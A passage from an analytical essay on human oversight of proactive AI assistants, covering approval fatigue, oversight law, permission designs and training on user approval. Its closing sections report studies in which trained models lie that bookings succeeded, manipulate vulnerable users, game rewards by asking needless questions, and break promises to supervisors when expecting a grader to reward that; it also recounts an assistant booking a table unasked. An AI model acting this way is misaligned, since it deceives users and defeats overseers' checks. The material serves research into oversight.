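Also, only some interruptions are supervision in the sense that matters here. Anthropic had its own model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. The rise with experience may also partly reflect which users stay. Those who reach 750 sessions are people the agent has suited, and those who distrusted it may have left early.

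The logs don't show whether a user considered a request before approving it. A programmer who approves a command in one second may have recognised it or may not have read it, and one who takes ten minutes may have been studying it or doing something else. The logs also leave out consequences outside the product. Anthropic acknowledges that a person may later review the work of an agent that seems to run alone, where the company can't see it. Claude Code's users are also mostly doing software engineering on tasks they set themselves, so they start with more context than someone who receives an unprompted offer.

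To test whether people notice bad requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, so the researchers knew which request should be refused. Approving it had no effect. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

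Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with habituation, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. A freelancer with forty proposals a day would come close to 50 requests daily.

The 13.6% may understate how well people protect their own property. The testers worked in a test environment that contained none of their own code, so a careless approval could hardly hurt them. They also had no reason to know what the environment's files were for. Anthropic also had a reason to show manual approval in a poor light, because it published the result in an announcement that it was making the automated check the default. But even if people caught four times as many such commands in their own work, they would miss nearly half.

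Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so people working on riskier systems may have preferred to approve by hand, and because the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions.

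### What restores judgment, and what it costs

One approach is to make the user think before the AI's answer can influence them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such "cognitive forcing" methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and choose a replacement that tasted similar. Depending on the group, they decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited for it, or saw it only if they asked.

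People relied less on wrong suggestions with these methods than with ordinary explanations. Agudo and colleagues note that no group that received wrong suggestions avoided automation bias completely. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a developer who chose designs by satisfaction score would probably drop the most effective ones. The methods also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others.

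The evidence conflicts on whether judging first improves the final decision or only the first judgment. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, the benefit disappeared at the confirming step. In an earlier study by Green and Chen, which Agudo and colleagues describe, people estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. One difference is that Green and Chen's participants gave a new estimate on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas a RisCanvi official, like a user with an "approve" button, starts from the machine's answer. If this difference explains the conflict, an assistant would do better to ask the freelancer to type the amount before and after seeing its figure than to ask him to confirm that figure.

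When the freelancer has forgotten something, such as the March article, the assistant could mention it, ask what fee he agreed, and show its invoice only after he answers. At 30 seconds a question, forty proposals a day would take him 20 minutes, so he would probably want this only for amounts above some limit.

Another approach is to ask less often about bigger things. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. A plan comes before the work, covers many steps and is in plain language, so people can judge it. Closer attention may not explain the whole gap, because plans may need changing more often than commands do, and rejecting a plan is an easy way to ask for a revision.

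The freelancer could instead approve a monthly billing plan that lists the clients, rates, due dates and late-fee policy. He would give one plan the attention he can't give forty invoices. But he wouldn't see an invoice that departed from the plan until after it was sent, unless the software checked each invoice against the plan and held any that didn't match.

Batching can help by reducing the time each check takes. Suppose that five of the forty proposals are invoices under the same contract. Checking one alone takes the freelancer six minutes, five for the contract and one for the invoice, which is more than the four minutes a check is worth to him. Checking all five together takes ten minutes, or two each, so it becomes worthwhile. Grouping proposals by client therefore matters more than grouping them by hour. Reviewing all forty at four o'clock would save interruptions, but the last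 proposals would come at the end of a long run of approvals, where Anthropic's testers did worst. An "approve all" button would remove the benefit of batching.

Unlike these methods, seeded tests show the user whether he is checking well. Airports run such tests by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether the screener reacts. An assistant's developer could slip in an invoice with the wrong amount, block it from going out, and tell the freelancer afterwards whether he caught it.

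With one test each working day, the freelancer would have about 20 results after four weeks. If he had caught three, his true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. That range is imprecise, but even the top of it shows that he is not reading carefully. He could then cut the number of proposals or stop pretending to check the small ones.

Tests take up the user's attention, since he has to examine something false each time. They also measure only whether he catches the kinds of errors their designer thought of, so someone who catches every wrong amount may still miss every omitted late fee. If he learns to recognise the tests, he may mistake a real error for one. He may also trust the assistant less if it regularly sends him false invoices, though he could reduce that loss of trust by agreeing to the tests beforehand and having a separate program run them.

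Agudo and colleagues propose reversing the roles, so that the person makes the decision, the machine gives a second opinion to catch human mistakes, and an outside auditor or committee settles disagreements. A court could have the resources for this. A freelancer would have to write his own invoices again and let the assistant check them for errors, so it would no longer do most of the work he wanted it to do. The arrangement might still suit the few large invoices where a mistake would do serious harm.

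### Nominal decisions in European law

Lawyers face the same question when a company says a person made a decision but that person only passed on a machine's result. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the affected person has explicitly consented. On a literal reading, a company could avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm".

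The EU Court of Justice narrowed that route in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score, and argued that the lenders who bought its scores made the actual decisions.

The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because the applicant could then ask only the lender how the score worked, and the lender generally would not know.

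This amounts to asking who had real authority. The lender had the formal right to grant the loan anyway, but the ruling depends on what lenders do with the score. The court did not say how often lenders must follow the score to count as drawing strongly on it. Agreement alone would be a poor measure, for the same reason that Claude Code's approval rate is. A loan officer who studied every file could still agree with a good scoring program nearly every time.

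Article 22 protects the person a decision affects, who is often not the person who approves it. If a newspaper's assistant scored freelancers for reliability and the editor dropped everyone with a low score, a freelancer who lost a large part of his income might rely on the ruling. The ruling would not help him if he approved his own assistant's invoices without reading them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

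*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that instructions do not prevent automation bias, which would make awareness a weak remedy. A provider could put a warning in the manual and leave the overseer just as likely to miss an error. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, which a seeded test would show. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the article requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. That should help if each looks at the evidence afresh, but it will help less if both see the system's answer first, since the review found automation bias in teams too.

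These duties have not yet started. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An assistant that only drafts invoices and books trains would normally fall outside both groups.

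For such assistants, disputes are more likely to be about what the user approved. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, recounts that the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It treated that request as approval to book a table, and he was left with a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel, who heads the AI governance organisation EqualAI, says California law now stops companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. That removes one defence in a case like Yeh's, but if a user had pressed "approve" on the booking without reading the cancellation terms, the company could still argue that the user agreed.

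## How software keeps an assistant from acting on its own proposals

An assistant that has no way to book a table can't book one by mistake when the user only asked for a list. This kind of limit works even if the user reads carelessly or the model misunderstands the request. OpenAI's dots have several such limits, at different points between finding a job and finishing it. Meta's Muse and xAI's Grok Bot also run in the cloud and need similar limits.

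### Reading without changing anything

When a dot has no assigned task, it looks through its owner's apps for ways to help. OpenAI calls this proactive research, and the dot's connections to those apps are read-only while it does this. If it finds the unbilled March article and concludes that the newspaper should get an invoice today, it can't send the invoice.

An assistant can give a lot of useful help just by reading. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) writes that when he rescheduled a flight, his dot warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he hadn't read.

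A new dot also has little to read. Voorhees (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Dots* that his dot could use only its own computer at first and asked for access to other tools when a task needed them. He thought the requests were well paced and didn't find them annoying. Shipper had frequent trouble with permissions and dropped messages, and advised most readers to wait a week or two. Both wrote after only a few days' use, when a dot still has to ask for most of its access, so later experience could be quite different.

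The read-only restriction applies only while a dot has no task, so how often it applies depends on what counts as a task. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users give dots goals and define what the dots may do on their own. If "keep my billing up to date" counts as a task, nearly everything the freelancer's dot does about invoices is assigned work, and the restriction rarely applies to it. The freelancer must then rely mostly on the later checks for protection.

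### Drafts and automatic review

*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot notices its user working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. After the user picks one, the dot shows the order details and waits for approval before ordering. This second approval is useful because the user hasn't yet seen the delivery fee or checked the address when picking a meal.

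Braze, a marketing software company, also requires users to confirm changes twice. When a user accepts a proposal from its assistant, Operator, the change appears on the dashboard but stays pending until the user saves or launches it by hand, so the user can see the result in place first. Users can turn on automatic approval for Operator's suggestions, but some actions, such as changing settings for a whole workspace, still require confirmation.

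Before a dot takes an action that could touch its user's accounts or share information, an automatic check called auto-review has to clear it. A separate monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern.

OpenAI had already released a feature of the same name in Codex, its programming agent, where a second agent reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a restricted workspace and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to do four of those seven, and the remaining three went to the user, who would have received all 720 requests under manual approval.

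That is a relief for a user who would have stopped reading long before the 720th request, but the reviewing agent also made 713 decisions the user would otherwise have made. The user keeps decision authority if auto-review only adds a veto on actions the user has approved, but hands that authority to another model if auto-review replaces the user's approval.

According to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, a Grok Bot action that matches one of the user's "ask first" rules always waits for the user, and the automatic review can't override this. An action that matches an "allow automatically" rule goes ahead only if the review finds no reason to stop it. If an action matches both kinds of rule, Grok Bot asks.

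Automatic review also has gaps. In its Codex documentation, OpenAI warns that the reviewer sees only requests to cross a boundary, and that it can make mistakes, especially in unusual situations. Without access to the terms the user and client agreed on, a reviewer might not flag an invoice for the wrong amount if it was sent to the right client from the right account.

### Rules and how long they last

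A dot's user can write Custom Rules that require approval for an action or block it. Some jobs, such as changing a password, always stay with the user. The freelancer might block access to his bank, require approval for invoices, and let the dot file receipts by itself. OpenAI also lets ChatGPT users set different permissions for two accounts with the same app, so an assistant could send mail from his work account but only read mail in his private one.

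Rules also have to cover what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. In Grok Bot, the request waits if the user is in a chat. If the work started without the user, the request expires after about ten minutes and the action does not run. Grok Bot therefore treats silence as a refusal, as the safety proposal requires.

However, the expired request may come with an offer to always allow such actions in future. Accepting it adds a standing rule but doesn't run the action the user missed. Suppose the freelancer returns from lunch to find he missed a question about one payment reminder. He may only want to clear his screen, but one tap can let the assistant send every similar reminder without asking him.

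Approvals also differ in how long they last. The card that Stripe issues to Muse works only for the purchase the user approved. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 OpenAI extended Wallet, which completes purchases in ChatGPT with the user's approval, to Plus subscribers in the United States. The same update let dots sign in to websites with saved passwords. Once the user approves a sign-in, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026).

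Suppose the freelancer approves a sign-in to the newspaper's payment portal on Monday so that his dot can check one fee. The dot may still be signed in on Thursday, when it finds a different job to do there. Auto-review should still check an attempt to submit something, but the dot would not need new approval to enter the portal, even though the freelancer approved the sign-in with the fee in mind.

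A permission to use an app can also come to cover more actions as the app changes. An accounting app that only drafts invoices today might be able to pay bills next month. When business administrators choose a custom set of actions for an app, OpenAI also lets them choose whether to enable all actions the app gains later, only those that read data, or none. Only the last option keeps the assistant from gaining actions that the administrator hasn't considered.

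### Activity lists and withdrawing permission

After the user approves an action, the software keeps a record of what the assistant does. A dot's Activity View lets the user watch work in progress and redirect it, and Voorhees's dot kept a list of its recent activity. He also found that each user had only one dot, with one long conversation that ChatGPT's search did not cover, so he had to scroll back to find something from earlier in the day. A freelancer who wants to know in June why a client received two reminders in March needs a record that can be searched by client.

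Recording an action doesn't reverse it. xAI tells users that approval controls only the proposed action and does not undo completed work. Withdrawing permission can take several steps. A user who deletes a Grok Bot still has to sign it out of websites, because its files and browser sessions stay on a computer that all of the user's bots share.

### Two designs from research

Products have added these limits piece by piece. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) offers a theory of how they could fit together. It starts from the "activation problem" of how an assistant decides whether anything needs doing now and, if so, whether to act, ask, monitor, wait or hold back.

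In one example, an assistant receives three notifications almost at once: an urgent warning about one of the user's work systems, several messages from relatives about something at the children's school, and a health alert because the user has been still for hours. The assistant should raise the warning first, hold the health alert until a pause, and summarise the messages later. If the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they would come first, and the assistant might pass the warning to one of the user's colleagues.

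In this theory, an assistant acts under a mandate, a standing authorisation that the user can revoke. Before it acts on something it notices, it must pass an "activation gate", where it weighs the situation against its commitments, authority, uncertainty and available responses.

Suppose a freelancer is in an interview when a newspaper's accounts department writes to say that its books close at three. He has authorized his assistant to ask him about invoices but not to send them, so the software blocks it from sending one. Asking immediately would interrupt the interview, so the assistant postpones the question until half past two. If the interview runs past three, the assistant still can't send the invoice, because postponing the question doesn't authorize it to act, even if waiting means missing the deadline.

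Dias Ferreira also separates the mandate from ownership. The owner keeps the assistant running and can shut it down, while the mandate belongs to the person it acts for. With dots, OpenAI's monitoring can stop an agent, but that doesn't give OpenAI the right to decide which invoices the freelancer sends. The freelancer can withdraw the mandate without controlling the servers. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how reliably a language model could apply such a gate.

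In Tang and colleagues' design, which discards unauthorised options before comparing the rest, each recorded permission specifies what it covers, for what purpose, which actions it allows and when it expires. The freelancer's entry might allow the assistant, until 31 December, to send the newspaper invoices for published articles at the contract rate. A dot's sign-in, by contrast, lasts as long as the website's session, whose length the freelancer didn't choose and may not know.

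The assistant also compares the best permitted option with staying silent. Suppose sending an invoice is worth 10, showing the user a draft is worth 7 and staying silent is worth 4. If the assistant doesn't have permission to send the invoice, its best option is to show the draft, which is worth 3 more than staying silent. If the user is in the middle of an interview, showing the draft might be worth only 2, so the assistant should wait.

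Tang and colleagues list authorisation and recoverable execution as separate requirements for a reliable assistant. By that standard, an assistant needs permission to take an action even if it can undo it.

### What preparation already does

The safety proposal treats preparation as harmless because the user can discard the draft, but discarding it does not undo everything the assistant did to produce it.

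To find the March article, the assistant had to read the freelancer's mail, calendar and contracts. Read-only access stops it from changing those records but does not keep them private. Tang and colleagues count gathering information unasked as an intervention in itself. Xcelcor advises dot users to check what their dot remembers and whether its work trains OpenAI's models, and leaving an invoice unsent settles neither question. A user who cares about privacy has to limit what the assistant reads, because by the time it makes a proposal, it has already read the records.

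Preparation can also cost money. OpenAI left dots out of subscribers' usage allowances for the first month and said that terms for each plan would follow. If background work counts toward an allowance, a dot that prepares ten unwanted drafts uses up part of what its user paid for. Preparation can also disclose information to other people by accident. Some websites save what a visitor types before the visitor presses "submit", so a half-completed form may already have given a company the freelancer's phone number.

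A finished draft also influences the decision it is meant to leave to the user. Suppose the freelancer could write the invoice in 20 minutes, or phone the editor for 10 minutes to ask whether the paper is short of money this spring. If the assistant has already prepared the invoice, the freelancer can send it with one click, so he may bill the paper when he would otherwise have phoned.

Drafts are still generally useful, since saving him 20 minutes is the reason to have an assistant. But the assistant has made only one of his options easier. When the choice is close, it could ask before preparing anything, or also draft a friendly note to the editor. The dinner demonstration does something similar by offering two meals before filling in either order.

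### Approval for a whole class of actions

Approving actions in advance saves the user more time than reviewing drafts, but it also hands more of the decision to the assistant. If the freelancer lets his assistant send "routine invoices" without asking, the assistant decides which invoices are routine. It could decide that the invoice for the March article is routine, despite the unclaimed late fee, and send it before he hears about it.

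The more broadly a rule defines the class, the more authority he hands over. xAI gives the example of automatically allowing one named command in one named folder, which leaves almost nothing to interpret. A rule for "invoices to the newspaper, at £400 per article, for articles it has published" is nearly as exact. xAI advises against broad rules, such as allowing everything in the browser, because websites change. OpenAI warns Codex users that broad rules often remove the boundary that auto-review is supposed to guard.

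Even an exact rule can allow more than the user intended. If the freelancer lets his assistant buy anything under £50, it can make 40 purchases and spend almost £2,000 without breaking the rule. A monthly spending limit would prevent that, and an expiry date would make him reconsider the rule periodically. He would make fewer decisions than if he approved each purchase, but he would still know the most he could spend.

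### Acting first and undoing later

Some designers would let the assistant take actions that the user can reverse without asking for approval. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) proposes sorting actions by what is at stake and whether they can be reversed, so that the user's attention goes to the few that need it. The examples in the table apply this proposal to the freelancer.

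| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The assistant acts and offers undo: it files a receipt. | The assistant acts and lists the change in a digest for later: it reorganises his tax records and keeps the old version. |
| Irreversible | A fixed rule decides: it acknowledges an editor's email. | The user decides first: it asks before sending a disputed bill. |

The case for this is partly arithmetic. Suppose each question costs the freelancer 20p of his time, and he wouldn't want 5% of the assistant's actions. If it misfiles a receipt, he notices 80% of the time and spends 50p of his time putting it right. Otherwise he loses £2. Acting first costs, on average:

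0.05 × (0.8 × £0.50 + 0.2 × £2) = £0.04

That is a fifth of the cost of asking. An unwanted invoice does more damage because the client has already read it. If each unwanted invoice costs him £50 in apologies and lost goodwill, acting first costs an average of £2.50 per invoice (0.05 × £50). Asking is cheaper, at £1.45 (£0.20 + 0.05 × 0.5 × £50), even if he carelessly misses half the unwanted ones.

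Undo can also give the user a better-informed choice, because he judges the reorganised folder itself rather than a description of it in an approval request. But the assistant still made the decision, acting at level 7 of the automation scale. The user's right to reverse it is useful only if he notices in time and can restore everything that mattered. In Fama and Jensen's terms, he has given up ratification and kept only monitoring.

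Undo works best where the effects stay inside the user's own files. Once another person is involved, the user can often restore the record without reversing what happened. If the assistant moves one of the freelancer's clashing calls, he can move it back in his calendar, but the editor will have received two messages about it and may have filled the original hour. If the assistant cancels a hotel room, someone else may book it. Private information that has reached a stranger can't be taken back.

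xAI's list of actions that deserve an explicit boundary is mostly of this kind. It includes sending messages, publishing, buying, accepting legal terms, and deleting or overwriting data. The last of these is the easiest to make reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. Sending is harder. Email programs that offer "undo send" do it by holding the message for a few seconds before it leaves. That gives the user a veto, as at level 6, and it doesn't help if he is asleep.

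### Training the model to leave the decision to others

These limits apply to actions that pass through the software's checks. Developers also train their models to raise concerns and leave the decision to people, and they publish documents describing the behaviour they want.

In October 2026, OpenAI made "faithfulness to human intent" the foundation of its Model Spec, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight, and instructions are usually the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A proactive assistant is in such situations most of the time, as when it looks for the March article without being told to.

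Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. If the newspaper's books close at three and the freelancer hasn't answered, missing the deadline would be correct behaviour under the draft. When Microsoft published the draft in September, it had not yet used it in training.

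Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude gives more attention to disagreement. Claude may object to a task and openly refuse it, but should not use deception or sabotage to resist the people overseeing it. It should preferably raise concerns before starting, because abandoning a task halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting. If the freelancer asked for an invoice that billed for an article he never wrote, an assistant following this guidance could refuse and say why. It should not quietly remove the item and present the result as what he asked for.

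With an ordinary invoice, all three documents would probably lead the assistant to show it to the freelancer and wait. They differ more when waiting has a downside. Microsoft's order of priorities determines in advance what to do about the three o'clock deadline, while a model guided by his intent has to infer whether he would rather be paid on time or be asked. His instruction to ask first should decide it, but a model with room for judgment could conclude that he hadn't thought of this case.

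Training is a poor substitute for withholding the "send" command. It makes unwanted behaviour less likely, whereas a read-only connection prevents some of it whatever the model concludes. But permissions can only stop an assistant from sending the invoice. They can't make it mention the late fee, which training can encourage.

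## What an assistant learns when approval is its reward

Training can also teach an assistant to leave the late fee out. Suppose the freelancer approves most invoices at a glance but often rejects those with a late fee that might annoy the editor. If the developer trains the next version to win more approvals, it will propose fewer late fees. The freelancer made every decision himself, but his answers changed which proposals he will see next.

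### Acceptance as a training signal

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) state this goal openly in *Proactive Agent*. Their agent should maximise the expected rate at which users accept its proposals, and the agent's silence counts as accepted when the user needed no help. They also built ProactiveBench, which PRISM's developers later used to test their assistant.

Lu and colleagues had nine language models suggest tasks based on recorded or simulated activity. Three annotators marked each selected suggestion "accept" or "reject", or rejected the whole set if the activity implied no task, and the majority decided. Of the resulting 1,760 entries, 1,640 were used to train a reward model that predicts whether a person would accept a suggestion. On the other 120, the model had an F1 score of 91.8% against the annotators' decisions, so it could stand in for the user in later tests. The annotators judged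 each suggestion before anyone carried it out, so their labels don't show whether the help turned out well.

Training raised one small model's F1 score from 60.7% to 66.5%, but about half its suggestions were still false alarms. Lu and colleagues noticed that the trained models still tended to offer as much help as possible. Letting a model make three suggestions at once also improved its score, because only one had to be acceptable. This reduced GPT-4o's false-alarm rate from 52% to 36%, although a real user would have had to read all three suggestions. In 2026, Liu and colleagues trained their small triggering model on these labels and used the same reward model to judge suggestions from 14 language models.

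Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on answers from real users. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it unasked, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for speaking is

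0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion. Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the answers for the next round of training.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. Training on acceptance can therefore reduce interruptions, as long as refusals lower the model's reward.

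### When easy approvals crowd out useful ones

The trouble starts when the proposals that people accept most often are not the ones that help them most. Suppose the freelancer's assistant can make two kinds of proposal:

| | File a receipt | Claim a late fee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that he accepts | 90% | 40% |
| Value to him if he accepts | £1 | £5 |
| Average value per proposal | £0.90 | £2.00 |

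If an assistant may interrupt its user ten times a week, ten suggestions about receipts bring nine approvals and £9, while ten about late fees bring four approvals and £20. Training on approval therefore favours the receipts. They would be the better choice for the user only if the time and annoyance of each refusal outweighed £2.20.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, met this problem with GitHub Copilot, which also suggests code unasked. Using data from 535 programmers, they wanted to show a suggestion only when it would save time, but they couldn't estimate the time saved. Their best estimate of how long a programmer would spend checking a suggestion explained only 13% of the variation in that time, so they instead predicted whether the programmer would accept the suggestion.

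In their model, a suggestion is not worth showing if the chance of acceptance is below

(time to check it + waiting time) / time saved if accepted

If a suggestion appears with no waiting time, takes six seconds to check and would save a minute, it is worth showing when the chance of acceptance is at least 10%. If it would save only eight seconds, the chance has to be at least 75%. A single threshold for both would hide some useful suggestions or show some that waste time. Mozannar and colleagues also found that using acceptance to choose between suggestions can lower their quality, because it can favour fragments over complete pieces of code.

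Acceptance also depends on what the user is doing at the time. In a smaller dataset from 21 programmers, a model used the code and the suggestion to predict whether they would accept a suggestion, with 62% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 84% when the model also had the programmers' descriptions of what they had been doing, such as thinking or checking documentation. If the assistant's developer sees only that a suggestion was accepted, they may attribute this to the suggestion's quality when the reason was its timing.

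The assistant gets a refusal after a poor suggestion but no answer when it makes no suggestion, so it learns nothing about the help it didn't offer. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback. If the assistant never mentions the unused photo library, it can't learn from a refusal or approval that the freelancer would have liked to cancel.

### What a rising approval rate can mean

Suppose the freelancer approves 60% of the assistant's proposals in January and 80% in June. The assistant may simply have learned what he wants. He cares about unpaid work and not about new software, so it now raises unpaid work more often. In that case, he would give the same answers even if he studied every proposal for an hour.

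The assistant may instead have learned what he will agree to. He says yes more often late in the day, or when the message doesn't mention the late fee. The assistant now messages him late in the day and leaves out the fee. If he had the missing facts and the time to think, he would refuse some of what he now approves.

Or the proposals may have changed what he wants. In January he hoped to write long features, but the assistant kept bringing him quick product reviews, which are easier to find. By June he is used to the steady money and likes the reviews. He approves them with full information, although in January he would have been unhappy to learn this was coming. People also change their minds for good reasons, so the change alone doesn't show that the assistant harmed him.

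The approval log looks the same in each case. To tell the cases apart, a developer would need to know what the user wanted before the assistant began and what he would say with better information.

### Incentives to change the user

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for when a system could gain by influencing something. In a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable is possible exactly when a path runs from the system's decision, through that variable, to its reward. Their example is a program that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the program may gain by stirring up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) summarises the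 condition as having both the ability and a motive.

An assistant rewarded for approvals meets this condition, because its proposals affect what the freelancer wants, which affects what he approves. The diagram shows that the incentive is possible but not how strong it is.

Everitt and colleagues propose that the developer train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the program for the clicks this model predicts. Changing the user's opinions then no longer increases the program's reward, because the prediction stays the same. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked without the influence of earlier posts. If the developer of the freelancer's assistant updated the model every month from the freelancer's latest approvals, the incentive to change his opinions would return.

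But a model of what he wanted in January may be a poor guide by June. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem using a decision model in which a person's preferences can change, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them. He rates the first step of this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further step at +100. After three steps the total is +100, so a system that adds up his ratings as he gives them gets the highest total by converting him.

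The result depends on whose judgment counts. Applied to the freelancer, four of the options work as follows:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| His at each moment | The assistant gains by steering him towards reviews early, if later approvals outweigh the first refusals. |
| His at the end | Any change he ends up happy with counts as a success. |
| His at the start | The assistant keeps pitching long features after he has good reason to give them up. |
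| His at the next answer only | The assistant gains from wording that gets a yes today and costs it his trust next month. |

A short planning horizon, as in the last row, rules out some influence, because a system can't learn a plan that takes longer than the period it is trained on. But it can also hide harm that appears later. Clickbait scores well if only the next click counts, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

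They compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious one lets the AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that qualifies. These results describe what an ideal optimiser would do, so they don't show that any present assistant has learned to change its user's goals. They do show that a developer who trains on approval is still choosing whose judgment counts.

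### What trained models have done

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

One group of users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed. They couldn't see the error, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the failure. After training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. When the researchers had another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

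In another test, people asked the model for advice as if it were a therapist, and only 2% of them gave good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged only them. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on such tests.

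Williams and colleagues used simulated users, who started every conversation, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The booking test is the closest to a proactive assistant, whose user often sees only a report of an action. If the freelancer got a confirmation directly from the railway, a false report would be much less likely to earn his approval.

Newer evidence comes from a product in use. In March 2026, Cursor reported that Composer, its coding agent, had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because its reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The agent would have edited less and less if Cursor had not noticed the change through monitoring and corrected the reward. Composer works on tasks that programmers set, but the result matters for the safety proposal, which treats asking as the safe choice. If a developer penalises bad actions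 but not needless questions, the freelancer may get so many requests that he stops reading them.

The most recent study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), examines what a model is trying to satisfy. It used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In such a run, an automated grader scores the model's answers. The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

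They then gave the models a coding job in which each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which made the job hard to finish. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Across 14 coding tests, models also sided more with the grader's presumed coding preferences as the run went on, while results on conflicts between users and OpenAI's leaders changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was weaker in some tests than in others.

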